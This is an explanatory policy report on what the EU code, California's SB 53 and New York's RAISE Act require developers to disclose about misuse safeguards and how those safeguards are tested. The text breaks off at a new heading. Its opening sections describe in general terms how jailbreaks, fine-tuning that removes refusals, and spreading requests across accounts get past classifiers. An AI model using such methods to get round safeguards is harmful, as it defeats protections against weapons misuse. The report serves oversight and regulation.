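# What the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and US state frontier laws require developers to disclose about misuse safeguards

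## What are misuse safeguards, and which rules make developers report on them?

The most capable AI models can help people with chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of that help would be dangerous if it went to someone who meant harm. Developers therefore build in misuse safeguards, which are measures that make it harder for a person to get serious harmful help from a model, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. For several years developers mostly decided for themselves how much to tell outsiders about these measures. Now the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act all call for some account of them, given to a regulator, the public or both. It is much less clear whether these rules push developers toward common measures of safeguard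 strength or let each one choose its own form of report. The answer depends partly on what a safeguard is and how it can be measured.

### Kinds of safeguard

Before training a model, a developer can filter documents on weapons development out of the training data. But much dangerous knowledge is also useful. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out that the biology that helps a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen. A model can also piece together the filtered information from harmless material.

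Later, in refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. This changes the model's responses but doesn't remove its knowledge, so the model can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs, or series of inputs, that get a model to give help its safeguards should have prevented. Rephrasing the request or breaking it into steps sometimes works. If a developer lets customers train the model further, a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the refusals.

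Many developers also add a classifier, a separate program that reads a model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. In the simplest version, a second language model labels each text as harmful or not. Another kind, the probe, needs less compute and reads the main model's internal activity instead of its words. Classifiers can miss a harmful project if an attacker spreads it over many innocent-looking questions or several accounts.

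Account monitoring acts on users rather than individual messages. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical but realistic deployment in which a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reads the log and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks keep banned users from simply opening another account.

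Finally, developers can restrict access to a model. They might let verified medical researchers use a version that discusses pathogens more freely than the one everyone else gets, or release a new model to a small group of partners before the general public.

The UK government's AI Security Institute divides safeguards slightly differently. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes system safeguards, which limit what a person with access can get out of the model, access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from using it, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures working as attackers learn. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer, for instance, retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. The institute leaves out protection against model theft, which the EU code also puts under a separate heading, "security mitigations". Misuse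 safeguards fall under the code's "safety mitigations", which are measures that reduce risk from a model's behaviour or use.

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the model), people can run a copy without an account that the developer could ban, and they can leave the classifiers off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) therefore see fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard such models, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

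### How testers measure their strength

The cheapest way to test safeguards is with a script. Suppose a developer writes 200 harmful requests, combines each with each of five known jailbreaks in turn, and runs the resulting 1,000 prompts on the model with its safeguards on. If 20 prompts get a useful answer, the attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that get past the safeguards) is 2 percent. Anyone can rerun the same script on a later model or a competitor's.

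A 2 percent success rate may be less safe than it sounds. An attacker who makes fifty independent tries at that rate has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. All 20 successes might also come from just one of the five jailbreaks, which would then work one time in ten. And the figure covers only attacks that the script's writers already knew about. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that robustness even to known attacks varies substantially between providers. Bengio and colleagues judge that attack success rates across the field have been falling but remain relatively high.

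Open-ended adversarial testing (also called red-teaming) gets at the attacks nobody scripted. Human testers receive a goal and find their own way to it, and what they produce is usually a measure of effort. Clymer and colleagues describe one careful version:

- Experts on the threat in question write a representative set of harmful requests.
- Each tester tries to get the guarded model to fulfil as many of them as possible, and the developer records how the number fulfilled grows with the hours spent.
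- A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model would have been).
- The developer does not actually ban testers' accounts, since constant bans would spoil the experiment. It adds to each tester's clock the time a ban would have cost, an estimate that comes from a separate team working only on getting around the identity checks.

This produces a curve for each tester, and the developer combines the curves into one estimate of how long an attacker would need. If the testers are less skilled or less motivated than a real attacker, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers compensate by giving testers at least the tools they expect an attacker to have, sometimes including access to the model's weights.

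In a bug bounty, the developer pays outside researchers who find and report new jailbreaks, under published rules on what counts. The programme can continue after release. If nobody claims the bounty, the safeguards may be strong, or the prize may be too small to attract researchers. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice might conceivably pay. The market price of a jailbreak then serves as a rough measure of how strong the safeguards are.

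The results of these tests are hard to interpret without knowing what the model could do without safeguards. Developers can build a "helpful-only" version, which answers every request, and compare the two. If the helpful-only version cannot explain how to grow a pathogen either, a low attack success rate on that topic reflects the model's lack of capability and doesn't show that the classifier works. Developers can also use the comparison to estimate risk. Clymer and colleagues first estimate the harm novices could be expected to cause with no AI assistant, then the harm with an unguarded one. They use the testers' hours to estimate how far the safeguards reduce the second figure. The risk the guarded model adds is this reduced figure minus the first. Several inputs to the calculation are expert opinions collected by survey, so the result is less certain than it looks.

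A scripted test gives a percentage, human testing tends to give a number of hours, a bounty gives a count of findings or a price, and the comparison with an unguarded model can give an estimate of added harm. There is no agreed way to convert one of these results into another, so even if two developers each report a well-conducted test, a reader may be unable to tell whose safeguards are stronger.

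### Existence, method and result

A developer can report that a safeguard exists, how someone tested it, and the results. Here is an invented example for a single classifier.

| What the report contains | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | A classifier screens all inputs and outputs for content on biological weapons. |
| Method | An outside firm spent 200 hours trying to get answers to ten harmful requests, with account bans switched off. |
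| Result | Testers got full answers to two of the ten requests, the first after 31 hours. |

The AI Security Institute makes part of this distinction when it recommends that developers list their measures in a safeguards plan and separately document "evidence of sufficiency", meaning evidence that the measures work. Splitting the evidence again into method and result is useful because developers can publish one without the other. "Our safeguards blocked 98 percent of attacks" gives a result without a method, and is of very little use to a reader who doesn't know which attacks were tested and how many tries each one got. A developer can also easily describe a long and serious testing programme without reporting the findings.

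Developers have decent reasons to withhold some of this information. Details of a classifier may be commercially sensitive, and a full description of a successful jailbreak helps attackers create the next one. The institute suggests that developers give outside reviewers their full justification and publish a redacted version. But these reasons apply most strongly to how a safeguard works, and less to how many hours the testers worked or how many of their attempts succeeded.

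### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Voluntary safety frameworks preceded the rules. These are standing documents in which a developer sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and many followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and counted 12 with measures to reduce risk from deployed models. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks vary substantially in scope and thresholds, and that no standardised external audit checks whether companies follow them.

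Both state legislatures cited this uneven reporting as a reason to act. California's lawmakers wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that not all developers report consistently enough, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is needed. The quotation comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same words. Standardised disclosure was therefore a declared purpose of both laws, so it is fair to judge them by whether they achieve it.

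| | EU code, Safety and Security chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding | Binding state law | Binding state law |
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; fuller duties if group revenue also exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
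| Who receives the documents | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for some reports | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for some reports |
| Date of effect | Code published 10 July 2025; Article 55 in application since 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models.

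California was the first state to enact a frontier law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so descriptions of the Act from 2025 are often out of date.

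### Who falls under the thresholds

The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its capability. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the states'. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU presumption but outside both state laws. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

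Under the state laws, the revenue threshold matters more for safeguard disclosure than the compute threshold. Only a "large frontier developer", with group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. A smaller company with an equally powerful model has to publish little beyond basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a developer with hardly any revenue of its own is still "large" if its group exceeds the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

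Both state laws also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over one billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it includes cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, the laws may therefore not require developers to describe safeguards against a person who closely directs a model as a hacking tool, although these are among the most common misuse safeguards.

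### Who has signed the EU code

In Europe, coverage also depends on whether a developer has signed the code. The European Commission listed 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

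The length of this list makes the safety chapter's reach look somewhat wider than it is. The chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says other providers may choose whether to sign it. The list does not show which of the smaller companies signed the chapter.

Meta declined to sign the code in the summer of 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*) and was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories a year later. NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

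Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the code. Providers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. When xAI announced its decision, Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that non-signatories also give up the legal certainty that comes with the code. But the code's objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

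In practice, signing the code changes how a developer reports to the AI Office. Before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market, a signatory must give the office a Model Report, a document about that model whose contents the code specifies. Meta, which has not signed the code, can make its case to the office in whatever form it thinks will satisfy the Act.

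## What does the EU code require developers to document and publish about safeguards?

The AI Act covers safeguard testing in a single phrase. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). It doesn't specify what the documentation must contain. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives signatories more detail. It has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures, and appendices on matters such as how to test a model.

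The code deals with safeguards mainly through reporting. The chairs said that the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". The final text also has no such indicators, so a safeguard doesn't have to reach any particular attack success rate. The developer must, however, document it extensively and give most of that documentation to the AI Office.

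The invented biological weapons classifier from the previous section illustrates what that involves. An outside firm attacked it for 200 hours and got full answers to two of ten harmful requests, the first after 31 hours.

### The safety framework

The developer first mentions the classifier in its safety framework, possibly before the classifier exists. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers for biological weapons. Each tier is a level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and at least one must be above what the model can already do. Measure 1.1 calls for "a high-level description" of the mitigations the developer would need at each tier. For example, the framework might state that any model able to guide a novice needs a classifier on its inputs and outputs.

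The code requires developers to list their safeguards, but it only requires the risk tiers to be measurable. A developer therefore needs a way to tell when a model has become dangerous, but it can list a classifier without setting a level of performance for it.

Some developers may choose to set one anyway. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. Its tier for chemical and biological weapons begins where a model can give expert-level guidance that significantly improves a non-expert's chances of making a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of users who want advanced help in these fields, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse, and install input and output filters. It must also verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming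 cannot discover a universal jailbreak", a single method that works on almost any harmful request. For the lower of its two cyberattack tiers, the template requires only "best-effort" refusal training and filtering.

METR points out that the code prescribes neither these tiers nor these mitigations. Another developer could require only "robust" filters and leave out the thousands of hours, which make the condition testable.

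The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. Developers choose their own criteria but must define them in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical because it stops developers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. The protection is limited, however, because a developer may revise its framework if it records the changes and the reasons for them in a changelog.

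Some frameworks may also include exceptions. Signatories and the AI Office meet in a taskforce meant to keep their application of the code coherent, according to the European Commission. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer may consider advancing its models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If a framework contains such a clause, the safeguards it lists may not be fixed conditions of release.

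A signatory must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must then review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if, for instance, its mitigations have become materially less effective. The review must record any occasions on which the developer failed to follow the framework, which should include releasing a model without a promised classifier. The code does not expressly require signatories to send the AI Office this review, only the framework and its updates, so the office may have to ask for it.

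### How strong does the classifier have to be?

The duty to put the classifier in place comes from Measure 5.1, which requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to train away the model's refusals. The developer must also consider its release strategy. A classifier might meet this standard if it runs on the developer's own servers, but hardly could if it is packaged with downloadable weights.

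The measure doesn't specify how robust mitigations must be. They have to keep risk acceptable, but each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard can therefore be higher at one company than at another, though it can still constrain a developer with demanding criteria, because the developer has to meet them.

Appendix 3.3 also requires model evaluations to assess how effective the safety mitigations are. The assessment must be broader and deeper the more the release decision depends on them. For example, if the model can't explain how to grow a pathogen even without safeguards, the classifier hardly affects the decision, and a short test would be enough. If the model can explain it without safeguards, the decision depends almost entirely on the classifier and the other safeguards, so the developer must try much harder to defeat them.

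Testers have to consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The last question matters a lot for classifiers, because a good test result from the week before release can go out of date as soon as users start sharing a new jailbreak.

The developer must also use "at least state-of-the-art techniques", but the appendix doesn't name any, so a developer could run scripts, hire human testers, offer a bounty, or combine all three. The depth of testing depends on how heavily a developer relies on its safeguards, so two compliant developers can produce quite different amounts of evidence.

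Measure 4.1 requires the developer to leave a safety margin when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for several kinds of uncertainty, including the possibility that someone will bypass the mitigations.

The developer of the invented classifier might decide that the risk is acceptable if a skilled team needs at least 20 hours to get its first full answer. The outside firm needed 31 hours. If the developer adds a 50 percent margin because real attackers may be more patient or more skilled, the requirement rises to 30 hours and the classifier just passes. With a 100 percent margin, the requirement is 40 hours and the classifier fails. The code doesn't set the size of the margin or require the developer to express it as a number.

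### Inside the Model Report

The developer brings most of this material together in the Model Report. The parts that bear on the classifier cover rather different things.

| Part of the code | What the developer provides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Model versions with different mitigations; topics the model should refuse | Existence |
| 7.2 | Justification for release, including the safety margin; conditions that would undo it | The developer's interpretation of the results |
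| 7.3(1)(d) | Risk with mitigations in place, compared with the fully elicited model | Result |
| 7.3(1)(e) | All relevant evaluation results, and how testers ran and scored the evaluations | Method and result |
| 7.3(1)(f) | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Raw evidence for the result |
| 7.3(1)(g) | Access and resources that evaluators had | Method |
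| 7.3(2) | All safety mitigations, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations | Existence, with some explanation of strength |
| 7.3(4) | New or updated mitigations planned for future versions | Planned existence |
| 7.4 | Available reports by external evaluators | Method and result, depending on the report |
| 7.5 | Material changes that affect risk management, such as less legible reasoning | Reasons why earlier results may no longer hold |

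Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification. For the classifier, the developer would explain why 31 hours of resistance is enough and what margin it applied. The developer must also describe how it decided to release and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

It also has to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These might include the publication of a universal jailbreak, or a new tool that makes the model better at laboratory planning. A specific list helps the AI Office hold the developer to reconsidering its justification if one of these events occurs. A vague list would be much less useful, but the measure doesn't prescribe how specific the conditions must be.

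#### Risk with and without safeguards

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to compare the risk with its mitigations in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". Elicitation means using techniques such as better prompts, extra tools and further training to bring out a model's capabilities. The most sensible reading is that the fully elicited model has no safeguards, though the code doesn't state this explicitly. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should get the model version with the fewest safety mitigations where appropriate, and they need enough engineering support to fix refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

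In principle, the comparison shows how much the safeguards achieve, but Measure 3.4 allows developers to estimate risk in words, numbers or both. One developer could report that its safeguards reduce the biological risk from "critical" to "moderate", while another gives ranges for the probability of an attack and the damage in euros. Both are acceptable under the code, but there is no way to compare them.

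The comparison also covers all the mitigations together, including protection against theft. If the developer reports a large reduction in risk, most of it may come from the classifier, or it may come from refusal training and account bans.

#### Evaluation results and samples

More precise information should come from Measure 7.3(1)(e), which covers "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". This item doesn't mention safeguards, but it covers tests of the classifier because Appendix 3.3 requires model evaluations to assess how effective mitigations are.

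On this reading, the developer has to report the firm's two successes out of ten, the tasks it set, how it ran the test and how it scored the answers. The scoring matters because, if the firm counted only complete answers, an attacker might still have learned something useful from the other eight attempts. The developer must also explain how scores compare across model versions and test settings. If the developer ran the same requests with the classifier on and off, the AI Office could see the classifier's own effect, which the overall comparison of risk doesn't show.

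The word "all" makes it harder for developers to report a flattering test and omit a bad one, although they still decide which results are relevant. This item does more than any other in the code to get developers to report their methods alongside their results. It doesn't specify which test to run, so one report may give a success rate and another a number of hours.

The random samples let the AI Office look at some of the underlying material, but five is a small number for a test of a safeguard. If a script ran 1,000 prompts and 20 got through, five random samples would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a success. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to add particular trajectories (records of what the model did during a task) if these materially inform the understanding of a risk. A successful jailbreak of the classifier would seem to qualify. The AI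 Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

Developers must describe the access and resources that their internal and external evaluators had. Evaluators' failure to bypass the safeguards is stronger evidence that they work after 200 hours with a helpful-only version of the model to practise on than after an afternoon with the public chatbot. Developers can let external evaluators send their part of this information directly to the AI Office.

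#### The description of the safeguards

Measure 7.3(2), the part most directly about safeguards, requires the developer to describe all its safety mitigations, how they meet the standard of Measure 5.1, and their limitations. In the example, the developer might report that the classifier is weaker in some languages or misses requests spread over a long conversation. The code's own illustration is that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour may make such behaviour harder to recognise later.

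This item doesn't require its own figures. A developer could explain in general terms why the classifier is robust and report the numbers with the evaluation results. A developer that had tested the classifier only lightly, on the grounds that the release didn't depend on it, might have few numbers to report.

The next item, on protection against theft, is more specific. The developer has to explain how far its security measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights. There is no equivalent reference for misuse safeguards, so the AI Office has to judge them largely by the developer's own standard.

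#### Outside reports and changes in the model

Measure 7.4 also requires the developer to provide any available reports by external evaluators who took part in the model evaluations. Confidentiality duties can limit what the developer passes on, and evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. The developer has to explain its choice of evaluator, or justify not having one. For the invented classifier, the firm's report would give the AI Office an account of the 200 hours written by someone other than the developer, which is especially useful if it differs from the developer's own.

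Measure 7.5 covers material changes in the wider risk landscape. One of its examples is a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has become less legible to humans. Some safeguards check this reasoning for signs of a harmful project. If the next model reasons in abbreviations that no monitor can follow, those safeguards may weaken even though nobody has changed them. A classifier that reads only questions and final answers would be less affected.

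Smaller companies may include less detail in the report to suit their size. Samwald and colleagues also state a general principle that documentation should be proportionate to the risk. One developer might therefore spend ten pages on a classifier and another spend one page on the same kind of classifier, with both complying with the code.

### Deadlines, updates and failures

Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Developers may redact only what national security laws require them to redact, so commercial sensitivity does not justify redacting a classifier's weaknesses or the number of successful attacks.

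Developers can, however, deliver part of the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they submit an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain only the material under Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The AI Office would then know why the developer considers the risk acceptable, but the public could be using the model for another three weeks before the office receives the evaluation results and the description of the classifier.

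After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. A newly published universal jailbreak could provide those grounds, especially if the developer had listed it among the conditions that would undermine the justification. The developer then has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and five business days after internal approval to provide it. If the developer deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, however, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before offering the changed model on the market.

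A developer must also provide a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a changelog. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has the opportunity to do) haven't changed. This exception doesn't mention progress by attackers, so a developer could arguably skip the regular report while public jailbreaks kept getting better, unless the jailbreaks had become good enough to undermine its justification.

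If the classifier fails and serious harm follows, the developer must also submit an incident report. If its model contributed to someone's death, the developer must normally submit an initial report within ten days of learning that it did. That report covers the harm, the chain of events and the response. The analysis of causes, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", can come later, with a final report due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. A jailbreak that leads to no serious harm doesn't by itself require an incident report, but the developer may have to update its Model Report.

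### Records the AI Office has to ask for

Developers must give the AI Office some of the most detailed material only on request. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep detailed descriptions of their safety mitigations and their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

An annex to the EU AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires providers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluation strategies and results in detail. Signatories to the code meet this requirement through Measure 10.1.

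These records cover whether a safeguard exists, the method it uses and its results. For the classifier, the Model Report might contain a few paragraphs on what it screens and where it is weak. The detailed description could add how the developer trained it, the score at which it blocks a message and what happens to a blocked user. The code doesn't list these particulars, so the records' usefulness will depend on how the developer interprets "detailed".

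Developers must also keep records of key decisions and of their reasons for choosing a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. They don't need to keep these records in one place and can compile them when the AI Office asks. The office could use them to find out why two developers tested similar classifiers in different ways.

### What reaches the public

The public is entitled to much less information. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of their safety framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material to keep their mitigations effective and to protect sensitive commercial information.

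A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. The AI Office receives much more information than this.

| | AI Office, in the Model Report | Public, where a summary is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | All safety mitigations and their limitations | High-level description of the mitigations |
| Method | Tasks, scoring, elicitation, evaluators' resources | No specific requirement |
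| Result | All relevant evaluation results, with samples; risk compared with the fully elicited model | High-level description of the risk assessment results |

The developer of the invented classifier could publish something like "We screen inputs and outputs for biological weapons content. With our safeguards in place, we assess the biological risk as acceptable." This would probably meet the minimum for that risk. Readers would learn that the classifier exists, but not that someone had attacked it for 200 hours or that two of ten requests had succeeded.

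The permission to remove commercially sensitive material is broad. A developer might argue that it covers a poor test result, because customers who saw it might choose a competitor.

How often developers must publish depends on what counts as "necessary", and the measure doesn't say who decides. In practice, the developer decides first. It could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. Others could argue for a broader reading, in which publication is necessary because outside researchers can find mistakes in a risk assessment only if they can read at least part of it. The recitals somewhat favour this reading, because they call for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, but they don't settle the matter.

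The code has a further exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, which it defines by comparison with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also have a good understanding of how the reference model works, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

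The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the risk.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference, including in safety mitigations, could be expected to increase the risk materially.

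A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model with the same classifier might well qualify for the exemption. The developer would still have to give the AI Office a Model Report, including a justification for using the exemption, but would not have to publish a summary. If the developer removed the classifier from the cheaper version, it would have a hard time meeting the third condition. A new flagship model that is clearly more capable in biology would also fall outside the exemption, so the exemption should not usually cover the models of greatest concern.

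The reference model may itself have no public summary, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having had a Model Report. The public could then have no summary of either the new model or the reference model. The exemption for safety frameworks is narrower and applies only if all of the developer's models are similarly safe or safer.

CSET argues that these limits significantly reduce public scrutiny of developers' practices. That is a fair criticism of the code's minimum requirements. Developers may publish more, and Measure 7.7 even allows them to give the AI Office its copy through a public link. The public would then see the same document as the AI Office, but the code does not require developers to do this.

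### Confidentiality

If a developer publishes a thin summary, the AI Office can't simply publish the full report instead. Under Article 55 of the Act, the information the office receives, including trade secrets, is subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act. The code applies the same principle to everything signatories send to the office.

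According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect intellectual property, trade secrets, and public and national security interests, among other things. They may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A developer could therefore keep a description of the classifier's weak points on file for ten years, while the AI Office could delete its copy much sooner.

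The European Commission's *Recital 167* describes the purpose of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation". A developer will probably write more openly about a classifier's failures if competitors and attackers can't read the documentation, and it may also share raw samples that would be dangerous to publish.

The drawback is that only the AI Office can compare the full reports, because researchers and customers have no access to them. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs said they expected the AI Office to receive "unique information" about developers' risk management and urged it to use these insights in work with other countries. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, and it does not affect the Commission's role in issuing warnings.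 If one developer's classifier held out for 31 hours and a competitor's for 300, the AI Office might learn this from the two Model Reports, but the public summaries could describe both classifiers in the same words.

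## What does California's SB 53 require developers to publish about safeguards?

California relies mainly on publication, whereas the EU code relies on confidential reports to the AI Office. A large frontier developer must post two safeguard-related documents on its website: a safety framework covering all its frontier models, and a transparency report for each new model. A state agency also receives some further material in confidence. These duties are in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code (reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

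### Safeguards in the framework

The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including industry standards, cybersecurity and internal governance. Three of the ten concern safeguards:

- applying mitigations for catastrophic risks, depending on what the developer found when it assessed the model's capabilities
- reviewing those assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
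- using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations

The developer of the hypothetical biological weapons classifier could probably cover all three in a paragraph. It might write that it adds a classifier to any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, that senior staff review the evidence on the classifier before each release, and that it hires an outside firm to attack the classifier. Readers would learn something about the company's procedures, but not how long the classifier must withstand the firm's attacks or what happens if it fails.

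Legislators added the word "approaches" in September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that the word replaced a duty to describe testing procedures and other matters "in specific detail". An earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that July in *SB 53* (2025), was more demanding in several ways.

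| | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the framework | The mitigations and how the developer assesses their effectiveness, in specific detail | How the developer approaches applying mitigations and reviewing their adequacy |
| Reproducibility | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments of risks and mitigations | No requirement |
| Results in the transparency report | Results of any risk assessment and any "risk mitigation assessment" | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
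| Outside evaluators | Their access before release, their independence, and limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
| Reasons for release | The developer's reasoning, if release would pose a catastrophic risk | No requirement |

The item on reproducibility is probably the biggest loss for anyone who wants to compare developers. Developers could still have run tests that nobody else could repeat, but having to admit this publicly would have given them some reason to design better ones.

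*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the enacted law would let a company state that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This seems slightly overstated, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document that declines to mitigate anything would hardly meet that definition. But the group is right that the law sets no minimum level of protection, and a framework that promises only one weak classifier would probably qualify.

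### The duty to follow the framework

The enacted law is stricter than the July bill in one respect, because it requires developers to "comply with" their protocol as well as write, implement and publish it. If a large frontier developer commits in its framework to having an outside firm attack the classifier before every release, it breaks state law and risks a civil penalty if it skips the test.

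This gives the framework more force than a voluntary policy, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. If a developer published a condition as testable as the one in METR's template, which refers to thousands of hours of red-teaming, it would have to meet that condition in California. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise of only "robust" filters.

Developers must review their framework at least once a year, and they can change the commitments in it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could use this procedure to drop a commitment quickly, even at the expense of public safety. Publication at least lets outsiders see that the commitment is gone and read the company's reasons, but the law sets no standard that those reasons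 must meet.

### What goes in the transparency report

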